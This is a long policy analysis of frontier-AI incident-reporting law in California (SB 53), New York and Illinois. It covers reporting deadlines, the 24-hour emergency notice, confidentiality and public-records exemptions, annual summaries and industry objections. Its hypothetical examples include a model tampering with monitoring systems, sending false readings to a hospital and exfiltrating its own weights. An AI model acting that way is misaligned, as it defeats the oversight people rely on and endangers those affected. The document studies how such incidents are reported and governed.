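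The report due on day 5 doesn't have to be complete, since all three enacted laws let developers file an amended report later, though none requires it. If the engineers find on day 20 that the model had also tampered with four other monitoring systems, the developer can choose whether to tell the state, unless the new findings amount to a separate incident. New York could close this gap without a new statute, because the New York State Senate's text lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident.

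The definition of an incident can delay a report much longer than an investigation does. The enacted laws count a theft of model weights as an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copies the weights on day 0 and uses them to hurt someone on day 90, and the developer connects the injury to the theft on day 100, the New York and Illinois reports are due on day 103 and California's is due on day 115. These deadlines would be the same even if the developer had known about the theft since day 1.

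From January 2027, a developer with customers across the country will have to meet the 72-hour deadlines, and it will probably send California a similar report at about the same time. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard for this reason. California's longer deadline could still matter for internal use. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a company that trains a model in California and uses it only there may only have to meet the 15-day deadline.

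### The 24-hour notice for imminent danger

SB 53 requires a developer to notify an authority within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The authority must suit the incident, and can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If a model were interfering with equipment at a chemical plant, the developer might notify the local police or fire department. Cal OES could be suitable in some emergencies, but the developer doesn't have to choose it.

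The act does not specify when the 24 hours start. Presumably they start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be well after it discovers the incident. In the example above, the engineers might learn on day 12 that the model had sent false readings to a hospital and that patients were at immediate risk. The emergency notice would be due on day 13, while the report to Cal OES might not be due until day 35.

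The drafters added this notice in July 2025. Until then, SB 53 had a single 15-day deadline for reports to the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted that with New York's 72 hours. It asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting and whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. Senator Wiener agreed to amendments that kept the 15-day deadline for ordinary reports and sent urgent cases to agencies better able to respond. The first wording required disclosure "as soon as practicable, and in no event later than 24 hours". The enacted text has only the 24-hour limit, so a developer that could call the police within an hour can wait until the twenty-third hour and still comply.

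The duty covers few emergencies because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. When the committee proposed the notice, a theft of model weights counted as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. A thief who copied a model and threatened to use it against a hospital the next day would have created both an incident and an imminent danger. The September amendments narrowed the definition, so the same threat would no longer require a notice.

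A near miss can now qualify for the fast track only if it falls under the deception clause and somebody is in immediate danger. Most will not meet both conditions.

A rule requiring notice whenever a frontier model is involved in an imminent danger to life would be too broad. People tell chatbots about plans to hurt themselves or others, so the rule could send police a large number of private conversations. A narrower rule could cover only the conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, such as expert help with a chemical weapon. The developer would have to notify an authority if that conduct put anyone in imminent danger, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

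### Does the emergency notice replace the ordinary report?

The 15-day duty in SB 53 opens with the words "Subject to paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) contains the emergency notice. On one reading, the emergency rule therefore replaces the ordinary one, so a developer that has called the police within 24 hours might think it has done all that SB 53 requires. The developer could also argue that the legislature inserted those words for a reason, since they were not in the amendments that the committee printed in July.

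The stronger argument is that the developer must do both. "Subject to" normally determines which of two rules applies when they conflict, and a call to the police doesn't conflict with a later report to Cal OES. The committee also explained in its July analysis that developers would still have 15 days to file the ordinary report after alerting law enforcement. If the emergency notice replaced that report, Cal OES might never hear from the developer about the most dangerous incidents, and its annual summary could omit them.

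New York and Illinois adopted the emergency notice nearly word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the amended New York law includes it. New York also copied the "subject to" wording, so the same question could arise there. Illinois left that wording out, and its act more clearly requires both disclosures. SB 1047's reporting paragraph had no emergency notice.

The fast notice makes the most difference in California, where it can bring a disclosure forward by two weeks. In New York and Illinois, it saves at most 48 hours if the developer learns of the incident and the danger together. In both states, the ordinary 72 hours begin with a reasonable belief, but the emergency duty begins only when the developer "discovers" the danger, and neither act defines "discovers". If a developer had good but unconfirmed evidence that people were about to die, its deadline for telling the state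 office would be clear, but its deadline for telling the police would be debatable.

### Where 72 hours and 15 days come from

The 72-hour figure probably comes from computer security. MultiState likened New York's original deadline to those for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organizations to notify a regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. European data protection authorities consider an organization aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. An organization that misses the GDPR deadline must explain the delay, but the American AI laws have no such provision.

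SB 1047's reasonable-belief test has a closer precedent in a US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report major cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* explains that the proposed rule gives operators 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and 24 hours from any ransom payment. Congress passed CIRCIA two years before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so his drafters may have taken both the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief test from it.

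CIRCIA's deadlines don't take effect until CISA completes its rule, and the agency is well behind schedule. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), Congress wanted a proposal by March 2024 and a final rule within 18 months of the proposal. Bright Defense puts the deadline for the final rule at 4 October 2025 and notes that the government later moved its target to May 2026. A lapse in funding for the Department of Homeland Security then delayed public meetings on the rule. In July, after CISA had held the meetings, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the new target. In September, the law firm Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) still described the final rule as forthcoming, possibly that month.

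The origin of the 15 days is less clear. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasts SB 53's deadline with New York's in a section headed "Adverse Event Reporting", a term familiar from medicine, but that section doesn't explain either number. The analysis also quotes a passage from Governor Newsom's expert working group about reports of medical complications and equipment malfunctions. Drug companies in the United States have 15 calendar days to report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration. The EU's rules on medical devices also allow 15 days for most serious incidents.

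The EU AI Act is another possible source, because it sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents. The committee named the Act among SB 53's inspirations, but did so when discussing which developers the bill should cover. The deadline seems most likely to have a medical origin, either directly or through the AI Act.

The difference between the two traditions makes some sense. An intruder may still be inside a network when the victim notices, so a few days can affect how much the intruder takes. A drug company often needs time to establish whether its drug caused a reported side effect. Incidents with frontier models can resemble either case. A theft of model weights requires a fast warning, but a puzzling change in a model's behavior may take weeks to interpret. Yet California, New York and Illinois each set a single deadline for ordinary reports, regardless of the type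 of incident.

### Deadlines that vary with the incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets different deadlines for different harms. It covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure or hiring. Providers must report a serious incident once they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to 10 days if somebody dies and to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

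Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but it gives no fixed deadline. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 in some other way.

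| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
| CIRCIA, once a final rule takes effect | Reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| CIRCIA, ransom payments | The payment | 24 hours |
| US securities rules, for public companies | Determining that a cyber incident is material to investors | Four business days |
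| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in the incident | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

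Tech Jacks Solutions, a website with guidance for compliance teams, compares Illinois's 72-hour deadline with the GDPR's and with the four business days in the securities rules. The securities rules start the clock when a company makes a determination, as New York's law partly does, but they also require the company to make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. This prevents a company from postponing its deadline by investigating slowly. SB 53 has no such requirement, and it would need one if courts decided that "discovering" an incident means confirming it.

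The EU code differs most from the American laws in how it treats stolen weights. It counts copying a model's weights out of a developer's systems as a serious cybersecurity breach, including when the model itself does the copying. A developer that has signed the code must report such a breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. In the example where a thief waited 90 days before hurting anyone, a developer that noticed the theft on day 1 would have had to tell the AI Office by day 6, while New York and Illinois would have heard on day 103.

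But the code allows 10 days to report a death, whereas New York and Illinois allow 72 hours if the death makes the event a critical safety incident. The code also requires developers to update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, while the American laws leave any follow-up to the developer.

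## Who receives the reports and who may read them

The public has no right to see the incident reports that developers send to Cal OES. It will have to rely on a yearly summary that leaves out the developers' names.

### Filing a report

Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to an online portal where frontier developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The portal also accepts the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers must send the state. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's work on cyberattacks. If the center's staff also read the reports, they should be well prepared to assess a theft of model weights, but they are probably less prepared to assess a case in which a model helped someone make a pathogen.

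SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and a note of any internal use. It doesn't require the model's name, the number of people hurt, the cause, or what the developer has done about it. Cal OES could ask for these details on its form, but a developer could object that the act doesn't oblige it to provide them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that reports must include "a detailed description of the event", which is more than the act's "short and plain" requires.

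The hardest part of the report for a company to write is why the incident qualifies. For a theft of weights, the developer has to state that somebody died or was injured as a result. Its lawyers will not want that statement in a government file, so they have a reason to argue that the theft doesn't qualify.

The item on internal use was not in the version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025. The developer's answer to it may affect who inside Cal OES can read the report, because SB 53 requires the office to limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. That requirement follows the rule on risk-assessment summaries, so the drafters may have had only the summaries in mind, but its wording also seems to cover an incident report that the developer has marked as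 internal. The act has no such rule for incidents involving a product on sale, even though an account of how a customer got around a safeguard could be just as useful to a criminal.

Members of the public can report incidents too. Governor Newsom's expert working group had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and the committee cited that advice. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but may leave the public's reports unread. This spares a small staff from having to read large numbers of complaints about chatbots. It also means an outside researcher who discovers a serious incident can't be sure anyone will look at the evidence.

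### What happens after the review

SB 53 doesn't define a review or set a deadline for one. Its reporting section doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand logs, interview engineers or order a repair. If a developer's description is too vague, the office can ask for more detail, but the developer doesn't have to provide it.

Cal OES or the Attorney General can also send the report to another public body that is better able to act on it. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. This requires them only to consider the risks, so they can still send a report that contains a trade secret. The July amendments had left the decision to the Attorney General's discretion and listed no risks to consider.

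The Attorney General may transmit incident reports even though developers don't file them with that office. This is probably because the Attorney General was the recipient in the July version. The sentence that allows this also covers reports from whistleblowers, which do go to the Attorney General.

SB 53 does not require Cal OES to forward incident reports to the Attorney General, although only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the act. Suppose a developer never tells the state that its model injured several people, and a newspaper reveals the injuries. The Attorney General would have to ask Cal OES whether it had received a report before knowing whether there was a case to bring.

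### The exemption from public-records law

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request a state agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES, as well as internal-use risk assessments and whistleblower reports. The exemption for incident reports has no end date, so a report filed in 2026 would still be exempt in 2040.

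California's constitution requires the legislature to explain any new limit on access to public records. In its July amendments, the committee explained that incident reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if the public saw them. This is a good reason to keep a report secret until the developer repairs the weakness it describes, but a less convincing one afterward. SB 53 does not distinguish between the two cases.

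The exemption applies only to reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so its wording doesn't cover a 24-hour emergency notice sent to another authority. California's general exemption for police investigations would probably protect a notice sent to a police department, but a notice sent to a fire department might be easier to obtain. Copies that Cal OES sends to a federal agency would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information.

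The exemption also does not prevent a developer from publishing its own account. A company can post the whole report on its website to warn competitors or to show that it handled an incident well.

SB 1047 did not exempt incident reports from the Public Records Act. The text that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 exempted the safety and security protocol, which is a developer's written plan for managing risk, and the outside auditor's report. The legislature's explanation for limiting access named the same two documents. The bill also let the Attorney General publish a whistleblower's complaint, with redactions, if doing so served the public interest, but it had no provision for publishing incident reports or keeping them secret.

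The public would not necessarily have seen the reports under SB 1047. California's general public-records exemptions cover the Attorney General's investigation files and let an agency withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. The Attorney General could probably have withheld a report that explained how to defeat a model's safeguards, but a requester could have challenged that decision in court and argued for the release of the harmless parts. SB 53's blanket exemption makes that argument much harder.

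### What the annual summary can reveal

Each year from January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed since the previous one. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 requires the office to send the summary to the legislature and the governor. It doesn't separately require publication, but the committee described the summaries as public.

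A useful summary might give the number of incidents of each kind and how many arose from internal use. Over several years, readers could see whether the numbers were rising. They could not learn which company had an incident, and probably not which model was involved or whether the developer had fixed the problem.

The small number of developers makes even this limited summary difficult to write. Suppose five companies are subject to the law and the summary lists two incidents, one of them a loss of control that injured a worker. If the press has already reported an injury at one of the five, readers will connect the two. If it hasn't, all five companies come under suspicion, including those with nothing to report. Each company can also subtract its own reports from the total to learn how many its competitors filed.

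Statistical agencies usually deal with this problem by withholding small numbers. The federal agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't publish counts of one to 10 patients. If Cal OES followed a similar rule, it might have to leave every figure out of its summary, perhaps for years. It could instead describe incidents in very general terms, such as "a model interfered with monitoring software", but a researcher could learn little from that.

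A summary with no incidents would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, or that developers concluded that what happened didn't meet the definition. For example, if model weights were stolen several times in a year but no one was injured, the summary could correctly report zero incidents.

Some incidents will appear in the summary late, because it covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed and the act sets no deadline for the review. If the office completes its first summary in January 2027 and doesn't review a report from December until February, the public may not hear of that incident until early 2028. The summary need not include reports from the public that Cal OES chooses not to review.

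The July amendments would have given the state more to summarize. They added a fifth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model first reached one of its developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk. Developers would probably have reported such events more often than deaths, and found them less embarrassing. The amendments also combined incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of outside audits in a single annual document. The enacted law dropped the fifth kind of incident and the audits, and the Attorney General summarizes the whistleblower reports separately.

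Cal OES does not say on its page how many reports it has received. Until the first summary appears, the public depends on voluntary disclosures by developers and on occasional official statements, such as Cal OES's testimony in August 2026 after the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### From a specialist division to an emergency agency

The first plan was to send reports to a new body with its own AI expertise. Under the April 2024 draft of SB 1047, which the California Legislature later changed heavily, developers would have reported incidents to a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology. The division would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have issued guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency, and appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to declare one. It would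 have run confidential meetings where developers could share ways of managing dangerous models, and could have charged fees to cover its costs.

That draft also required the division to publish anonymized incident reports, so a researcher might have read an account of each incident with the company's name removed. The later summaries under SB 53 are aggregated as well as anonymized, which means researchers get combined information about all of the year's incidents.

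By the time SB 1047 passed, the Board of Frontier Models had replaced the Frontier Model Division, but the bill required incident reports to go to the Attorney General. SB 53 originally did the same, but was amended in September 2025 to send them to Cal OES.

| Text | Recipient of incident reports | What the state had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Frontier Model Division | Anonymized incident reports |
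| SB 1047 as passed | Attorney General | Nothing specified |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Nothing specified |
| SB 53 with the July committee amendments | Attorney General | Annual anonymized and aggregated report |
| SB 53 as enacted | Cal OES | Annual anonymized and aggregated report |

The reason for the last change, from the Attorney General to Cal OES, is unclear. The committee's July doubts about how quickly the Attorney General could respond don't seem to explain the move to an emergency agency, because the 24-hour notice already sent urgent cases to authorities that the committee called better equipped to respond swiftly than the Attorney General. In September, the committee repeated the sentence making that comparison but replaced the Attorney General with Cal OES, so it evidently didn't expect Cal OES to be much faster.

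An attorney general who receives a report has to consider whether the developer broke the law, and the developer knows this when it writes the report. An emergency agency usually has to find out who is in danger and bring together the police forces, hospitals or utilities that can help. Cal OES cannot sue a developer under SB 53, so a developer may be more willing to admit to the agency that a safeguard failed or that nobody understands the cause.

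Aviation offers some support for this idea. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalize pilots, has NASA collect confidential safety reports from them. NASA removes the names before the FAA reads the reports, and pilots who report receive some protection from penalties. SB 53 gives developers a much weaker assurance. Cal OES can send the Attorney General a full report that names the company, and nothing in the act prevents the Attorney General from using it as evidence.

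Separating the recipient from the enforcer also has a drawback, because Cal OES may read a report that describes a clear violation and have no duty to tell the only office that can act on it.

### New York and Illinois

In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The department already collects notices of cyber incidents from banks and insurers, so it has experience with confidential reports and short deadlines. A dedicated office could also develop knowledge of AI that an agency responsible for wildfires and earthquakes may not. The office resembles the Frontier Model Division of April 2024 more closely than anything in California's final law does.

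Illinois requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, who can seek penalties and receives every report as soon as it is filed. From January 2027, a developer with customers in all three states will often have to send the Illinois attorney general the same facts it sends Cal OES, so any extra candor California hoped to gain by choosing an emergency agency may not last long.

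New York and Illinois also require annual summaries. Apart from any exemption in the AI acts, both states' general public-records laws let agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger people or expose weaknesses in computer systems, so a journalist is unlikely to obtain a complete incident report in either state. If each state chooses different categories for its summary, researchers might still find details in one that another leaves out. But the summaries will probably cover mostly the same incidents, so adding the three states' totals would count many incidents more than once.

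### The dispute over confidentiality

Companies objected mainly that SB 53's disclosure rules would expose trade secrets and show attackers where a model was weak. Most of the surviving criticism concerns other documents, but the same arguments apply to incident reports.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote to the committee in July 2025 about the transparency reports that developers must publish with new models. It warned that malicious actors "could exploit disclosed model weaknesses or mitigation gaps". It said the right to redact was not enough, because a developer also had to describe what it had redacted and why, and that description might itself point to a vulnerability. It added that publishing this much detail would increase developers' legal and reputational risks, even when the harms were speculative.

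In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected in a joint letter, even though the legislature had by then replaced the requirement that developers publish their internal-use risk assessments with one that they send confidential summaries to Cal OES. In the letter, which the committee reprinted, the groups argued that Cal OES would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the rules could make people less safe.

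This point is stronger than the complaint about publication, and it also applies to incident reports. An exemption from public-records law blocks records requests but doesn't prevent hacking. An office that collects accounts of how several companies' safeguards failed becomes a more attractive target with each report. SB 53 has a need-to-know rule and a duty to protect reports from unauthorized access, but both apply only to reports related to internal use. The best protection for other incident reports may be their brevity. In a "short and plain statement", a company can tell the state that a customer defeated a safeguard without explaining how.

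SB 53 protects incident reports from public records requests much more fully than from lawsuits. An injured person's lawyer cannot get a report through a records request, but California's records law leaves in place the ordinary rules of discovery, under which each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. The lawyer could ask the developer for its own copy, including the passage that explains why the event was a critical safety incident. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, bars litigants from obtaining its reports in discovery or using them as evidence, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision. Adding one might lead to franker reports, and injured people could still sue using the developer's logs and other internal records.

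The opposite criticism is that the legislature conceded too much. A finding in SB 53, which Cal OES repeats on its page, calls for reporting that gives "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. But the public does not get the incident reports or any timely information about incidents. In July, the committee worried that if only the Attorney General could read the reports, other decision-makers might overlook significant risks. Its remedies were the annual summary and the power to share reports. These help the governor and the legislature more than they help an engineer at another company or a university researcher trying to work out why safeguards fail.

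The industry groups' letter suggests a better compromise. It quotes the working group's advice that developers should disclose details of specific vulnerabilities carefully, "with advanced notice to actors in the supply chain" who can repair them, before any wider disclosure. The groups quoted this as a warning against disclosure, but it describes what computer security researchers have long done, which is to tell the people who can fix a problem and give them time before publishing. SB 53 names no private company that Cal OES may warn, and it doesn't make reports public after the problem is fixed.

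A state could follow that sequence without revealing much that would help an attacker. It could let the receiving office warn other developers in confidence as soon as the office understood an incident, then publish an account a year later with the dangerous technical details removed. Readers could often guess the company, since there are so few frontier developers. That would embarrass some developers and might make them more cautious in what they report. But aviation investigators have long published accident reports that identify the airline, and researchers would learn far more about how these models fail from a delayed account than from an annual total.

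## What compliance demands of developers, and the objection about burden

New York and Illinois require the same four short entries in an incident report as California does, according to insurance-industry publisher IRMI's article *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and Morrison Foerster's guide to the Illinois act. Before writing those entries, a developer has to notice that something went wrong and decide whether it meets the definition of an incident, and the laws regulate very little of that work.

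### From an alarm to a filed report

| Step | What the three enacted laws require | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an incident | Nothing in the reporting duty itself | Which logs to keep, and who watches them |
| Deciding whether it qualifies | A decision in time to meet the deadline | Who decides, and on what evidence |
| Drafting | The four entries | How much detail to give |
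| Legal review | Nothing | Whether to have one, and how long it takes |
| Filing | Delivery to the right office by the deadline | Who has authority to file |
| Amending | Nothing; an amended report is optional | Whether to send later findings |

Deciding whether an event must be reported is probably the most time-consuming step, because a developer may have to rule out many events for each one it reports. Suppose its monitoring raises 500 alerts in a year, and an engineer can dismiss 490 of them in half an hour each, or 245 hours in total. If each of the other 10 takes two engineers and a lawyer three days, that adds 720 hours, and the company may still have nothing to report. However, it would have investigated most of those alerts anyway to fix its product, so the time added by the law is closer to the lawyer's 240 hours.

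The lawyers also have to check the wording, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a report under the deception clause has to explain why that risk has increased. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that recent amendments had exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An engineer's honest early estimate should be exempt even if it later proves wrong.

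Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) advised developers to evaluate whether they could identify and report an incident within 72 hours. The reporting rules don't require a drill, but a company could use one to test this by giving its staff the logs of an invented incident on a Friday evening and timing their response.

### No duty to look for incidents

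In all three states, the duty to report does not require developers to look for incidents. It begins only when a developer learns of an incident or of good evidence for one, so a developer that keeps few logs will learn of fewer incidents and owe fewer reports.

SB 53 comes closest to a monitoring duty in its rules on safety frameworks. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that includes its approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer that promises in its framework to review the logs from internal agents daily must do so or risk a penalty, but one that promises only "appropriate processes" has committed itself to very little. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework.

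The July 2025 draft required the developer's protocol to describe in specific detail the procedures for monitoring incidents, whom the company would notify, and how quickly it would take each step. The legislature replaced this with a general phrase about identifying and responding to incidents.

The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would also have required developers to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could attribute a model's actions to that model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). This would have made incidents easier to trace after somebody noticed the damage, but it still would not have required developers to watch for them.

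A law could require developers to keep the logs of their most capable agents for a fixed period and to review serious alerts. That would cost far more than filling in a form, so the objection about burden would be stronger. But the present rules give an advantage to companies that don't look for incidents, and a monitoring duty would remove that advantage.

### Penalties for failing to report

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident in California risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no such penalty. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and Morrison Foerster notes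 that private parties can't sue under the act. SB 1047 had higher limits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those limits are $10 million and $30 million. But that penalty depended on harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so a developer that failed to report a near miss might have paid nothing.

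### Who objected, and to what

Trade groups and companies made several complaints about the work these bills would create, but only some of the complaints concerned incident reports. The table lists five claims. "Trade coalition" refers to the California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology associations, which in September 2025 included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

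| Claim | Who made it | Bill | What it was aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is too little time to investigate | Trade coalition | SB 53 | Incident reporting |
| The triggers are vague | Trade coalition | SB 53 | Incident reporting, among other things |
| | Chamber of Progress | SB 53 | The definition of catastrophic risk |
| | Governor Hochul | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | The whole bill |
| Smaller developers can't cope | Chamber of Progress | SB 53 | Safety protocols |
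| State rules duplicate each other | Anthropic, in a letter supporting the bill | SB 53 | State regulation in general |
| Reporting diverts staff during a crisis | Nobody directly; Chamber of Progress argued that paperwork diverts resources from innovation | SB 53 | Safety protocols |

In the 2024 debate over SB 1047, the committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce on two provisions other than the 72-hour incident report. These were an exemption that developers had to claim before training a model and the duty to be able to shut a model down. The committee replied that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", pointing to the $100 million cost threshold, the risk assessments that companies already claimed to carry out, and the limits on the shutdown duty. It was defending the bill as a whole and did not discuss the 72-hour report in that defense.

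### Time to investigate

In July 2025, the trade coalition told legislators that SB 53 gave developers no flexibility to investigate, because they might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. The objection is stronger against the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

The best reply is that the laws don't require all the facts. SB 53's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires only a "short and plain statement" at first. The bill's July text had no provision for amending a report. The September text added one, possibly in answer to this complaint, but the coalition repeated the complaint in its September letter without mentioning the change.

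The GDPR also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, and it requires more information than the AI laws do, including the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the measures taken. Organizations can provide the information in stages if they can't provide it all at once. Companies have worked under that rule since 2018, so a short first report in three days is clearly feasible. But AI developers may not be able to say much of value by then. A company can often count the customer records in a stolen database, but it may need weeks to understand why a model tampered with its monitoring.

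The entry on why the incident qualifies requires a conclusion, but in New York and Illinois the developer may have only a reasonable belief that it qualifies when the report is due. The developer should be able to state the evidence for that belief and add that the investigation is continuing.

The coalition also asked for a right to cure, meaning at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The July amendments to SB 53 included a cure period for the least serious violations, such as publishing a document late, which gave developers 30 days from a notice by the Attorney General. The enacted law has no cure period. The coalition's request is reasonable for a missing web page, but it would defeat the purpose of an incident deadline. If the 60 days also ran from a notice, a developer could keep an incident secret, wait to see whether the Attorney General found out, and then file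 without penalty.

The coalition's stronger objection was that a $1 million fine is excessive for what might be a paperwork error. But SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so a report that arrives a day late with one entry missing should draw a fine much smaller than the maximum.

Reporting an incident could divert staff during a crisis, although the trade groups didn't apply that objection to incident reports in the letters the committee reprinted. The engineers who understand the incident are usually the people trying to stop it. But a lawyer could probably write the four entries after a short conversation with one of them. Follow-up questions could take longer, particularly if several state offices call on the same afternoon, though in California, at least, the developer can put off answering them.

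### Vague triggers and altered models

The trade coalition asked the legislature in July 2025 to "eliminate vague triggers" for incident reports. It also complained that SB 53 used three overlapping terms: catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability. The Chamber of Progress said companies might face investigation over what a model could enable rather than what it had demonstrably done.

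The September amendments addressed much of this by merging dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and leaving the deception clause as the only one that depends on risk alone.

A company that can't tell which incidents it must report may report too many. This has happened with data breaches. In September 2018, less than four months after the GDPR took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone of the UK Information Commissioner's Office said its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to his staff, that their breach didn't need reporting. But only a few companies train frontier models, far fewer than the GDPR covers. Even if each of them sent Cal OES several unnecessary reports a year, a small team could read them all.

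Vague reporting rules seem more likely to produce too few reports than too many, because a company that decides for itself whether an incident qualifies, and may later face a lawsuit, has reason not to report when it is unsure.

The coalition's most specific objection to incident reporting concerned models that other companies had altered. It argued in July that SB 53 would require incident reports that were "infeasible for a developer who does not control the AI system involved". For example, a software firm might download a frontier model with public weights, retrain it to run machinery, and lose control of it, injuring a worker. The original developer would have no logs and might learn of the accident from a newspaper.

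A full investigation would indeed be infeasible, but the developer could still report the date and a plain description of what it had learned. California also requires no report until the developer discovers the incident. In September, the coalition asked the legislature to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. SB 53's reporting section contains no such exclusion, so the complaint about vagueness is still valid on this point.

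### Small developers

The Chamber of Progress wrote that the detailed safety plans in the July draft of SB 53, which it called "extensive protocols," would place a heavy administrative burden on start-ups and smaller companies. But on scope, the trade coalition argued that the bill should depend on the risk of the model rather than the size of the developer, because small companies could build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

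The legislature partly accepted both positions. In July, the committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups. Companies below it would also have been exempt from incident reporting. The enacted law raised the threshold to $500 million for frameworks and penalties but required every frontier developer to report incidents. In September, the coalition wrote that the bill applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which was wrong about incident reporting.

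The requirements affect few small companies in practice. In June 2024, the committee wrote that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed to reach SB 1047's threshold. Developers have since passed that level, but a training run of 10^26 operations is still a very large project. The number of companies that can afford one will probably grow as computing gets cheaper. The July amendments to SB 53 deleted a proposed finding that the threshold covered only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

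The legislature's fiscal estimates cover the state's costs but not developers'. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, to set up the reporting system, review the reports, investigate, publish summaries and enforce the law. The department said it couldn't absorb the cost without new funding. The final bill assigned the reports to Cal OES instead, so the estimate no longer matches the division of work.

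The department's expected spending on the entire program gives a rough sense of scale. If a developer earning $500 million a year spent that much on compliance, it would spend 0.4 percent of its revenue. For a start-up earning $50 million, the share would be 4 percent, which is a serious cost. But such a start-up doesn't have to write a framework or send quarterly summaries, and in most years it will probably have no incident to report, so its actual costs should be a small fraction of that.

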